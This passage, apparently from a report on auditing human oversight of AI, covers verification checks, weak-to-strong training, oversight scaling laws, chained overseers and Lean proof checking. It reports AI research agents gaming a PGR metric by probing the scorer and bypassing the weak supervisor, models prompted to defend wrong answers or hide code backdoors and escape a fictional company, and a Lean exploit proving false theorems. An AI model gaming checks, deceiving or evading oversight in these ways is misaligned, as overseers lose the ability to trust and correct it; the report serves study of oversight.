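Suppose a model multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can use a standard shortcut to check the answer, which is to multiply the inputs and the claimed answer by a random column of numbers and compare the results. Done correctly, each check exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. If the person does each check correctly 99% of the time, a wrong answer has at most a 3.3% chance of passing five checks. The person doesn't have to do the full multiplication or know how the model did it.

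More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the model gives an adequate reply with probability at least a, a true claim is guaranteed only an (a × c)ⁿ chance of passing. In the matrix example, with a and c both about 99%, this is about 91%. The team calculates that a person who repeated the whole multiplication by hand would accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time, because a long calculation gives people more chances to make mistakes. But these human error rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the method with people.

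The conditions are hard to meet even for simple tasks. Take a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and catch the failure 99% of the time, provided the organiser's mistakes are independent.

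The ZIP fix is even harder to check because the claim that no archive can write outside the "uploads" folder covers an unlimited number of archives, and nobody knows how likely the employee is to choose one that breaks the fix. Zhang and colleagues accept that their guarantees may not cover claims about what a program does with every input. A formal proof that a computer can check would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to state the right property to prove.

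Questioning a model without such guarantees can lead the questioner to accept wrong answers. In the team's simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer strategically, Haiku accepted it in 18 of 198 cases. On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones, so Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

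### The assisted-overseer test

An auditor can combine these designs into one test. A panel of the company's actual overseers, using the tools they use at work, judges a set of the model's outputs. The auditor knows which outputs are correct but doesn't tell the panel. The auditor then compares the panel's judgments with those of overseers working without the tools, and with a policy of approving every output.

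Suppose the company's model writes 200 security fixes, 40 of which are faulty, and the company is considering two AI assistants to help its reviewers. The figures below are invented.

| Who decides | Faulty fixes caught | Sound fixes rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (approve everything) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 160 | 80% |
| Reviewers alone | 16 of 40 | 24 of 160 | 76% |
| Reviewers with assistant A | 28 of 40 | 16 of 160 | 86% |
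| Reviewers with assistant B | 6 of 40 | 2 of 160 | 82% |

Both assistants raise the share of correct decisions above what reviewers achieve alone and above what the company would get by trusting the model. But reviewers catch fewer faults with assistant B than without it, and they improve their score mainly by agreeing with a model that is usually right. An auditor of human control should therefore not be satisfied with assistant B, even though a company that wants accurate decisions might be.

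Even assistant A's lead over trusting the model is uncertain. Its reviewers corrected 28 decisions and spoiled 16, a difference that chance could explain (p is about 0.10). If the auditor doubled the number of fixes and the rates stayed the same, the result would be statistically significant, assuming the decisions are independent.

The auditor should avoid several shortcuts that made sense in the experiments:

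- The outputs should be the model's own, with faults in roughly their usual proportion. If half are wrong, as in consultancy, trusting the model looks far worse than it is.
- The panel should include the strongest and weakest reviewers on the rota. Bowman and colleagues had reason to exclude people who knew more than the model, but the auditor is measuring the team that does the work.
- Reviewers should have their normal time limit and should not learn the answers until the test is over.
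- No reviewer should see the same fix twice, and the auditor should decide at random who gets the tools.

The tools that assist reviewers also need scrutiny. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that criticism written by models has helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invent problems. Such critics could raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Asking reviewers to name each flaw would help the auditor spot rejections based on invented ones.

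### When there is no answer key

The test needs questions with known answers, but a duty of human control matters most on tasks that, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, people by definition struggle to evaluate. An auditor therefore has to assume that overseers who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on questions without them.

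This is open to doubt because the story experiments used questions on which careful readers had all agreed, whereas an overseer's hardest cases often divide experts. Hiding the story also reduces the judge's information but not their skill. An employee who can spot a false claim about a page they haven't seen may still be unable to follow an advanced argument when they have every page.

Training may widen the difference between questions with and without an answer key. Wen and colleagues found that a model misled people far less often when it was rewarded for correct answers instead of approval. A company can do this only where it knows the correct answers. Elsewhere it may have to reward approval, the kind of training that made wrong answers more convincing. The test could therefore overstate how well overseers judge the model on questions without an answer key.

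An auditor can partly test the assumption by varying the gap between the reviewers' ability and the difficulty of the work they judge. If junior reviewers with the company's tools judge fixes almost as well as senior reviewers with unlimited time, there is some reason to think that senior reviewers with the same tools could judge work slightly beyond their own ability. The auditor should repeat the comparison with less experienced juniors and harder fixes, since oversight tends to fail more often as the gap grows. If the juniors' hit rate falls steeply from one step to the next, the senior reviewers' good results on familiar work are a poor guide to how well they will judge a much stronger model's work.

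An auditor can test overseers on real cases that nobody could mark at the time by scoring their decisions once the outcomes are known. But a security fix that nobody has broken after a year may still have a fault too subtle for anyone to have found. If the auditor counts all such fixes as sound, they will record a false alarm against an overseer who correctly rejected one with a hidden fault.

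## Weak models supervising strong ones

A company has a limited number of junior and senior reviewers, so an auditor can vary the capability gap between overseer and system only a little. Researchers can vary it far more by replacing the human overseer with a small language model. One group trained strong models on a weak model's judgements and measured how far the strong models outperformed the weak one. Another had weak models try to catch strong ones misbehaving, and fitted curves to the results. A law could use such a curve to limit the capability gap, provided the curve also holds for human overseers.

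### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained three models for each task. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, meaning they trained it further on that one task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, some of them incorrectly. Next they fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers and used its score, the strong ceiling, as the measure of what the large model can do on the task.

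A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would copy every mistake. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student outperforms the supervisor, and it occurred in almost every setting the team tried. The likely reason is that the large model already learned a lot about the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. The team measures the improvement as performance gap recovered (PGR):

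PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. Scores of 88%, 89% and 90% also give 0.5, so an auditor who knows only the PGR cannot tell whether the student gets 25% of answers wrong or 11%.

The large models came from the GPT-4 family, and the results varied a great deal by task.

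| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of two-choice language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 across the widest gap) |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
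| Reward modelling (predicting which chatbot reply people prefer) | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the replies without the ratings (0.1 to 0.2 more) |

Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how companies train chatbots, and it had the worst results. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less in chess, so an auditor cannot assume that a good result will hold when the gap widens.

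When the gap was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language questions, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mainly theoretical paper, also warns against training too long, and finds that the gains depend on the weak model's accuracy and on whether its confidence matches how often it is right.

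Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. A system that learns exam marking from teaching assistants might learn to give full marks to long, neat proofs because the assistants do. In the experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but nobody had pretrained them on the output of small models, whereas companies pretrain models on vast amounts of human writing.

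The second is that the large models' pretraining data may have included similar tasks, because people discuss science questions and chess online. No such examples exist for skills that no person has. As a partial check, the team had AlexNet, an old image-recognition network, supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. The student still clearly outperformed AlexNet. This is mildly reassuring, although recognising the objects in those images is something people already do well.

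### Critics and borrowed practice

Some 2026 methods require less of the weak model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answer, and the strong model then revises it. On 60 contest mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% alone raised the stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%, a gain of two problems. On an instruction-following test with another pair of models, the score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

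Some of that larger gain probably comes from having a second try. When the strong model had 16 attempts at each instruction and needed only one success, it scored 77.8% alone and 90.8% with critiques. It still scored 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques chosen, where possible, because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On hard science questions, these bad critiques eliminated the benefit, so the content of the critique did matter there.

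Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning, then train a stronger model to change in the same direction. One stronger model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, although its small teacher scored only 51.3%. Training the same model simply to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%.

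Both methods still need an answer key. Jin and colleagues keep a critique for training only if it leads to a correct revision, which they can recognise only if they know the right answer. The small teacher model in the other study was trained on problems whose answers a program could check. Many contest mathematics problems can be checked this way, but a reviewer of security fixes often has no such check.

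### Agents that did the research

In one setting, AI agents raised the PGR far more than human researchers did. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise the PGR for two small open models whose task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

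Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the agents' ideas carried over to other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, and the model's score rose by half a point, which could be noise. They tested only one idea in one simple form, so a better attempt might succeed.

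The agents also found ways to cheat. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so they could find right answers by changing one prediction at a time. Suppose the test has 1,000 two-choice questions and the ceiling is 30 points above the supervisor's score. Changing one prediction moves the student's score by 0.1 points and the PGR by about 0.003. If the PGR rises, the new answer is right. Agents did this for the questions they were least sure of. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they didn't need the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught but had predicted none of these tricks.

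Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. If a regulator made PGR a compliance target, a company's agents would presumably find shortcuts of their own. An auditor should therefore score the finished method once, on tasks the agents have never seen.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents known faults to repair, such as deception and flattery of users. Starting the agents with human-written ideas did not improve their results. The team chose faults that existing benchmarks could score, partly because people may miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise.

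### The missing ceiling

Calculating PGR requires three scores, each based on an answer key. Suppose experts can mark 300 of a system's outputs. From these, an auditor can estimate that the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 75%. Estimating the ceiling takes many more correct answers, because a model has to be trained on them. Without those answers, the auditor knows only that the ceiling is probably between 75% and 100%, which puts the PGR between 0.375 and 1. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the student already does everything the large model can do or falls far short of that.

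If nobody can check whether any outputs are correct, the auditor can only compare the student's answers with the supervisor's. If they differ on 20% of yes-or-no questions, one of them is right each time, so the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 20 points below the supervisor's to 20 points above it. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) cites work that found, more generally, that weak labels cannot determine a model's accuracy without strong assumptions about how they relate to the true labels. A few known correct answers can help a lot. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) calculates how many are needed to measure how useful a weak supervisor is to a student, though only for a simple kind of learner and with experiments on synthetic data.

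Even a PGR of 1 would prove little about human control, because PGR measures how well the student performs. It would give an auditor reason to believe that poor labels did little damage in training. But the supervisor might still be unable to find a single mistake in the student's work, and a duty to judge outputs depends on that ability.

### Ratings for the overseer and the system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured that ability more directly. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. Each model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess:

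chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Here E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is the Houdini's. Only the difference between the ratings affects the Guard's chance of winning. Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games, and a Guard needs a lead of about 382 points to win 90% of the time.

The team then plotted these game ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected each line to start flat, because a model too weak to follow the rules gains nothing from being slightly more capable. They expected it then to slope upwards, and to flatten again once play is perfect, as it can be in noughts and crosses. If the Guard's line is steeper than the Houdini's, oversight becomes easier as both improve.

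| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Who gained more from general ability | Estimated Guard success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being voted out by five villagers while secretly killing them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge, against an opponent arguing the other side | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Houdini | 10.0% |
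| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in five simulated months | Guard | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, since a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. A model that already writes a working fault almost every time has little room to improve in this way, so the trend may not continue.

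All four percentages are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The percentages also assume the best possible number of intermediate overseers, so a lone Guard would do no better. The team's blog post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls quickly towards zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, which is even further outside the range of the data.

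An overseer's skill may predict how badly oversight fails better than the skill gap between the overseer and the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to win a judge model's approval for their answers to school mathematics problems. The judge's skill tracked how badly it was eventually fooled more closely than the gap did, although the study was too small to separate the two formally. If skill matters more, two companies with the same gap could have very different oversight, and a law that limited the gap would also need a minimum skill standard for overseers.

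### Chains of overseers

A company could try to oversee a much stronger model in several small steps. People, or a model they already trust, check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole process works is the product of the chances at each step.

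Suppose the final system's general rating is 800 points above the first overseer's. Suppose also that catching a fault is much easier than hiding one, so an overseer with the same general rating as the system has a 600-point advantage in the game. If each point of general rating adds one point to both game ratings, the formula gives these results.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
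|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 95% | 65% |

Four steps nearly triple the chance of success, while eight do slightly worse than four because there are more opportunities to fail. Without the 600-point advantage, one step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps would do even worse, so a chain is a good idea only where checking is easier than cheating.

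The evidence from training is mixed. Burns and colleagues passed labels through two intermediate models before training the largest one. This helped in chess, but in early tests it helped only a little on language questions and not at all in reward modelling.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps fail independently. If the first overseer wrongly trusts a deceptive model, that model becomes the next overseer and may approve others like it. The later records would then look excellent. An auditor should plant errors at every step, including some that a deceptive overseer would have reason to ignore.

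*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that in a chain of reviews where each judge sees only what the previous judge passed on, later judges cannot have more detailed information than earlier ones. For example, if a manager sees only a one-line summary of each security fix, a director who reads only the manager's summary cannot have more detail about the fixes than the manager does.

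It is also unclear whether a chain would satisfy a duty of human control, because people would directly oversee only the first and weakest model. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the high-risk system itself, so a company would have to argue that relying on a chain of models to supervise it amounts to the same thing.

### A limit on the gap

Now suppose a law requires overseers to catch at least 90% of serious faults. An auditor tests a company's reviewers against several models of different strengths and fits a curve to the results. Let g be the system's lead over the reviewers in general rating, and A the reviewers' advantage when the two are equal. If each point of lead costs the reviewers one point in the game, then

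success = 1 / (1 + 10^((g − A) / 400))

Success reaches 90% when A exceeds g by about 382 points. If A is 500, the largest permitted gap is 118 points.

The reviewers are rated 1,300 and the company's current model is rated 1,400. With a gap of 100 points, the predicted success rate is 91%, so the company complies. In September its supplier releases a model rated 1,480. Switching to it would widen the gap to 180 points and lower predicted success to 86%. The company would then be in breach of the law, even though its reviewers are as careful as they were in August.

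It could keep the old model, or use the new one only for work that is easier to check. It could also give the reviewers better tools, which would have to be worth at least 62 points. Adding an intermediate overseer would make oversight less likely to succeed, because each of the two 90-point steps would succeed about 91% of the time, and both would succeed only about 83% of the time.

The limit is also imprecise. If the 95% confidence interval for A runs from 450 to 550, the largest permitted gap could be anywhere from 68 to 168 points. A regulator who used the low end would find the company already in breach with its old model, while one who used the high end would allow a gap at which reviewers might catch only 87% of faults. The law should specify which end to use, because otherwise companies will choose the high one.

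Whether 90% is strict enough depends on how much harm a failure does. Engels and colleagues point out that American rules require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. If each new release carried a separate 10% chance of a permanent loss of control, people would probably have lost control by the seventh release. Raising the success rate to 99.99% would require a 1,600-point lead. Reviewers with a 500-point advantage could achieve that only with a system rated 1,100 points below them, and there would be little reason to buy a system that weak.

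### From model overseers to human ones

The auditor in this example tested real reviewers. A regulator who wanted to save money by borrowing a curve from experiments between models would need all of the following to be true:

- People have a place on the scale. Chatbot Arena rates models' answers and has no rating for a reviewer. An auditor could have the reviewers play against the same Houdinis as the model Guards and give them the rating of the Guard that did equally well, but this rating would hold only for that task.
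- The system's rating still means something. Models outgrow tests, and people may vote for charm. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses strong older models to compare newer models' answers in pairs. Changing the judge affected its predictions much less than replacing the comparisons with absolute scores.
- The experiments cover the gap in question. A curve fitted to gaps below 300 points is weak evidence about a gap of 400.
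- People's success declines with the gap as a small model's does, even if people make different mistakes.
- The system behaves at work as it did in the game. The researchers told their Houdinis to deceive, but a company's model may make honest mistakes, or may have learned in training to deceive more skilfully than a prompt can make it.
- The faults are similar. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors were often obvious to humans, and that real attacks can spread across several files.
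- "Success" takes account of false alarms. In Backdoor Code as the paper describes it, the Guards judged only programs with a working backdoor, so the game apparently did not measure false alarms.

The last three conditions concern the work as much as the overseer, so they could fail even if people and small models were equally good at spotting faults. A borrowed curve, like a capability score, is probably most useful for deciding when to retest the reviewers.

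A company could also control the failure rate without predicting it from a gap. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weak overseers score each action a strong agent proposes against a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The more the scores differ from those for the default, the larger the penalty on the action. After every action, the method adjusts the weight of the penalty:

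new weight = old weight + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action caused a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted violation rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 10%, one violation raises the weight by as much as nine safe actions lower it, so the violation rate settles at no more than about 10%. In a software test, weaker overseers kept the violation rate of a stronger agent that was trying to do harm close to the chosen level.

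This method suits a law that sets a numerical limit on violations, and it makes no assumption about how capable the agent is. But it requires feedback after each action on whether a violation occurred. If a bad security fix goes unnoticed for a year, the method counts it as safe and loosens the controls slightly. The auditor should also check how often the agent falls back on the default, because a company can meet any violation target with an agent that does nothing.

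## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A program that checks mathematical proofs accepts a step only if it follows fixed rules, so it can't be misled by a persuasive argument, as a person or a small language model can. Mathematics is therefore the clearest case in which people can verify work they could not have produced. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers spent two months on it before one of them found a critical gap, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. Wiles took more than a year to repair the proof and publish it. In August 2026, AI agents wrote a proof of the same theorem in a form that a computer can check from beginning to end.

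### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a theorem consists of a statement, which is the claim, and a proof, which is the series of steps that establishes it. A person or an AI system can find the proof by any method, but a small program called the kernel must accept every step. A Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of the community's discussions, says the kernel is a couple of thousand lines of code.

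One example is the statement that every multiple of 4 is even. A number n is even if n = m + m for some whole number m. Given n = 4k, the proof sets m = 2k, and the kernel confirms that 2k + 2k = 4k. The kernel would reject m = 3k, because 3k + 3k is 6k.

A capability gap does little to weaken oversight of computer-checked proofs because the overseer needs to understand only the statement being proved. A more capable model may write a proof that nobody can follow, but the kernel checks it by the same rules as any other. A proof of ten million lines just takes longer to check.

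### Three results from 2026

| Result | Lines of Lean | What people had to check to know what it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | One line of ordinary arithmetic |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | A statement already in Lean's main library |

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents proved it in 11 days. People sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal. The agents invented thousands of intermediate statements and reviewed each other's. One false lemma passed a review before another agent found a counterexample. Even if nobody had caught it, Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, would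 not have accepted a proof of it. Badly chosen intermediate definitions could not have weakened the result either, because the final statement doesn't use them.

According to its documentation, the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics". Building it takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, which an auditor could rent.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's agents took 24 days to formalise it. The list includes 26 exceptional groups, and the theorem's statement needs a definition of each. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's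 system proved it.

A computer-checked proof that every finite simple group is on a known list is good evidence against definitions that leave a group out. If the code had misdefined the Monster, the largest exceptional group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if one definition were so loose that it covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first for definitions that cover too much.

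On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. He had worked with Claude. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he released only code, with no paper. A day later, experts certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and specialists had vetted it.

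Mathematicians could therefore be sure the hypothesis was true before anyone had published an explanation of why. This would satisfy a duty to judge an AI's output but not a duty to understand it.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it to see whether the proof would pass. For an even number n, the formal statement in effect asked for primes p and q such that

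p + q − n = 0

This is not equivalent to p + q = n, though it looks the same. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 6 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the statement for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem as written is true.

Someone who can't read Lean could still have caught this by trying an example. For n = 20, the proof supplies 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and the pair had the right sum for only one of them.

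Mistakes in stating a theorem are less dangerous when they make it too strong than when they make it easier to prove. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. It is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it would fail and somebody would probably investigate. When a mistake makes the theorem easier, the proof succeeds, so there is no failure to prompt an investigation.

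A formal proof can also differ from the paper published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. If they are right, the formal theorem can still be correct, but readers cannot rely on Lean's check to verify the argument in the paper. They also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the general case, and people can still check a short statement.

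Lean includes a tool called comparator for matching statements. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends it for AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file, which contains the statement but leaves the proof blank, and the AI system submits a solution file. Comparator then checks that the solution's statement and every definition it uses match the challenge, that the chosen kernels accept the proof, and that the proof makes no forbidden assumptions.

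Comparator cannot detect a mistake in the challenge file, so Lean users try to keep these files short and build them only on Mathlib, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. An auditor could also ask two mathematicians to write the statement separately, then require a formal proof that their versions are equivalent. This would catch a mistake by one of them, but not a misunderstanding they shared.

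Some statements are too long to check easily. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage. Unchecked definitions could cause such damage, because later theorems would build on them.

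### Extra assumptions and faulty checkers

A Lean proof can rest on axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. Three are standard, but an author can add others or leave a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean treats as another axiom. A single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows why an auditor should list the axioms a Lean proof depends on. The firm found that Lean's logical definition of one text operation gave an empty result, while the compiled program returned the whole text. The contradiction let the firm "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as accepted, as usual. But the list of axioms contained a fourth entry beyond Lean's standard three.

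The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel accepted the proof because it had skipped a check. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before the report.

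Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist, concluded in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that independent checkers have a poor record, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. De Moura, who created Lean, argues that the method still works because the false proof needed two distinct bugs. This seems right as long as auditors use current versions. But two checkers protect less against deliberate attack than against accident, because someone who knows a bug in each can write one proof that exploits both, as Kumar's did.

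Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote under close supervision. Assuming that standard set theory is consistent, its proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not bugs in the compiler that turns it into a working program. The developers therefore produced a second version in another programming language. Lean's Kernel Arena also tests checkers on both invalid and valid proofs, which in effect measures their hit and false-alarm rates with planted errors.

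In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. That is reassuring about present models, but an auditor has little reason to rely on it, because running several checkers takes few resources.

### Verified software

Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that engineers have used proof assistants to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. AI can now complete many of the steps in these proofs. The hard part is the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do.

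Suppose the company with the ZIP program demands a proof that every file's path begins with "uploads". The original, faulty program meets this specification, because "uploads-private" begins with "uploads". The kernel would accept a valid proof, and the attacker would still get in. Requiring every file to be written inside the folder itself is better, but a program that never writes a file also meets that requirement.

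An auditor can test a specification by planting bad programs and seeing which ones satisfy it.

| Program | Path begins with "uploads" | File lands inside the folder | File lands inside, and every legitimate file is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original faulty program | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Program that writes nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Correct fix | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Even the strictest specification must define a legitimate file. It must also accurately describe how the operating system treats links, because a link inside the folder can point outside it.

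Even a good specification covers only the properties it states. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* describes proofs that every function in a software project called L4YAML eventually finishes. A function can finish and still return the wrong answer, so its correctness would need a separate proof. A proof about a program's logical definition also doesn't help if the compiled version behaves differently, as the bug that Trail of Bits found shows.

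### Work without a specification

Nobody can write a complete specification for good medical advice. A program can check that an insulin dose is below a limit and that the arithmetic is right, but it cannot check whether the patient's recorded weight is correct, whether the patient will eat dinner, or how much risk the patient would accept to avoid side effects. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and in medicine the premises are often uncertain.

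The same difficulty arises in business strategy, where people also disagree about what the company's goals should be, and in deciding which research questions are worth pursuing. Overseers in all these fields still have to weigh arguments in ordinary language, which people did unreliably in the debate experiments.

Checking part of such work is useful but can mislead. If a treatment plan is labeled "verified" because a program confirmed the dose calculation, a busy doctor may assume that the diagnosis was checked too.

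### The share of outputs with an independent checker

An auditor can therefore ask what share of a system's consequential outputs has an independent checker, and who reviewed the specifications. Consequential outputs are those that could do serious harm if wrong. A checker is independent if the AI system can neither alter nor persuade it, which rules out tests that the system wrote for its own code.

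Suppose a security company's model produces 1,000 consequential outputs in a month.

| Output | Number | Has a machine-checked proof | A person also reviewed the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes with a formal specification | 400 | 400 | 240 |
| Fixes with ordinary tests only | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice to customers during attacks | 250 | 0 | 0 |

The company could truthfully report that an independent program checks 40% of the outputs. But the model wrote 160 of the specifications used in those checks and nobody read them, so only 24% of the outputs are checked against a specification that a person wrote or read. If bad advice does ten times as much damage as a bad fix, the auditor should count each piece of advice ten times, which lowers the share to about 7%. The other outputs depend on human judgement, which the auditor has to test with planted errors.

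OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October. According to Xena, about 290 theorems came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. Buzzard also puts the share of papers with code at around 45%, so the share whose main theorem appears in Lean is between about 35% and 40%. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who counted every paper with code would have overestimated how much Lean had checked.

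A company could also inflate the figure by counting intermediate steps. The Fermat project proved 29,511 theorems, but people wanted only the last one, so the auditor should count only final results. The auditor should also decide which outputs are consequential before learning which have checkers. Otherwise the company may classify whatever it cannot check as minor.

The people who review specifications are overseers too, and the auditor can test them in the same way. The auditor could mix some misstated specifications with sound ones. A misstated specification might include a path check that compares only the first few letters, or a subtraction that stops at zero. If a reviewer approves the misstated ones, the company's machine-checked proofs give much less assurance than a reader would infer from its figures.

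## AI-written research inside AI companies

A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that an experiment was worth running or that the team drew the right conclusion from it. AI companies still rely on people for those judgements, while models write most of the code and do a growing share of the research.

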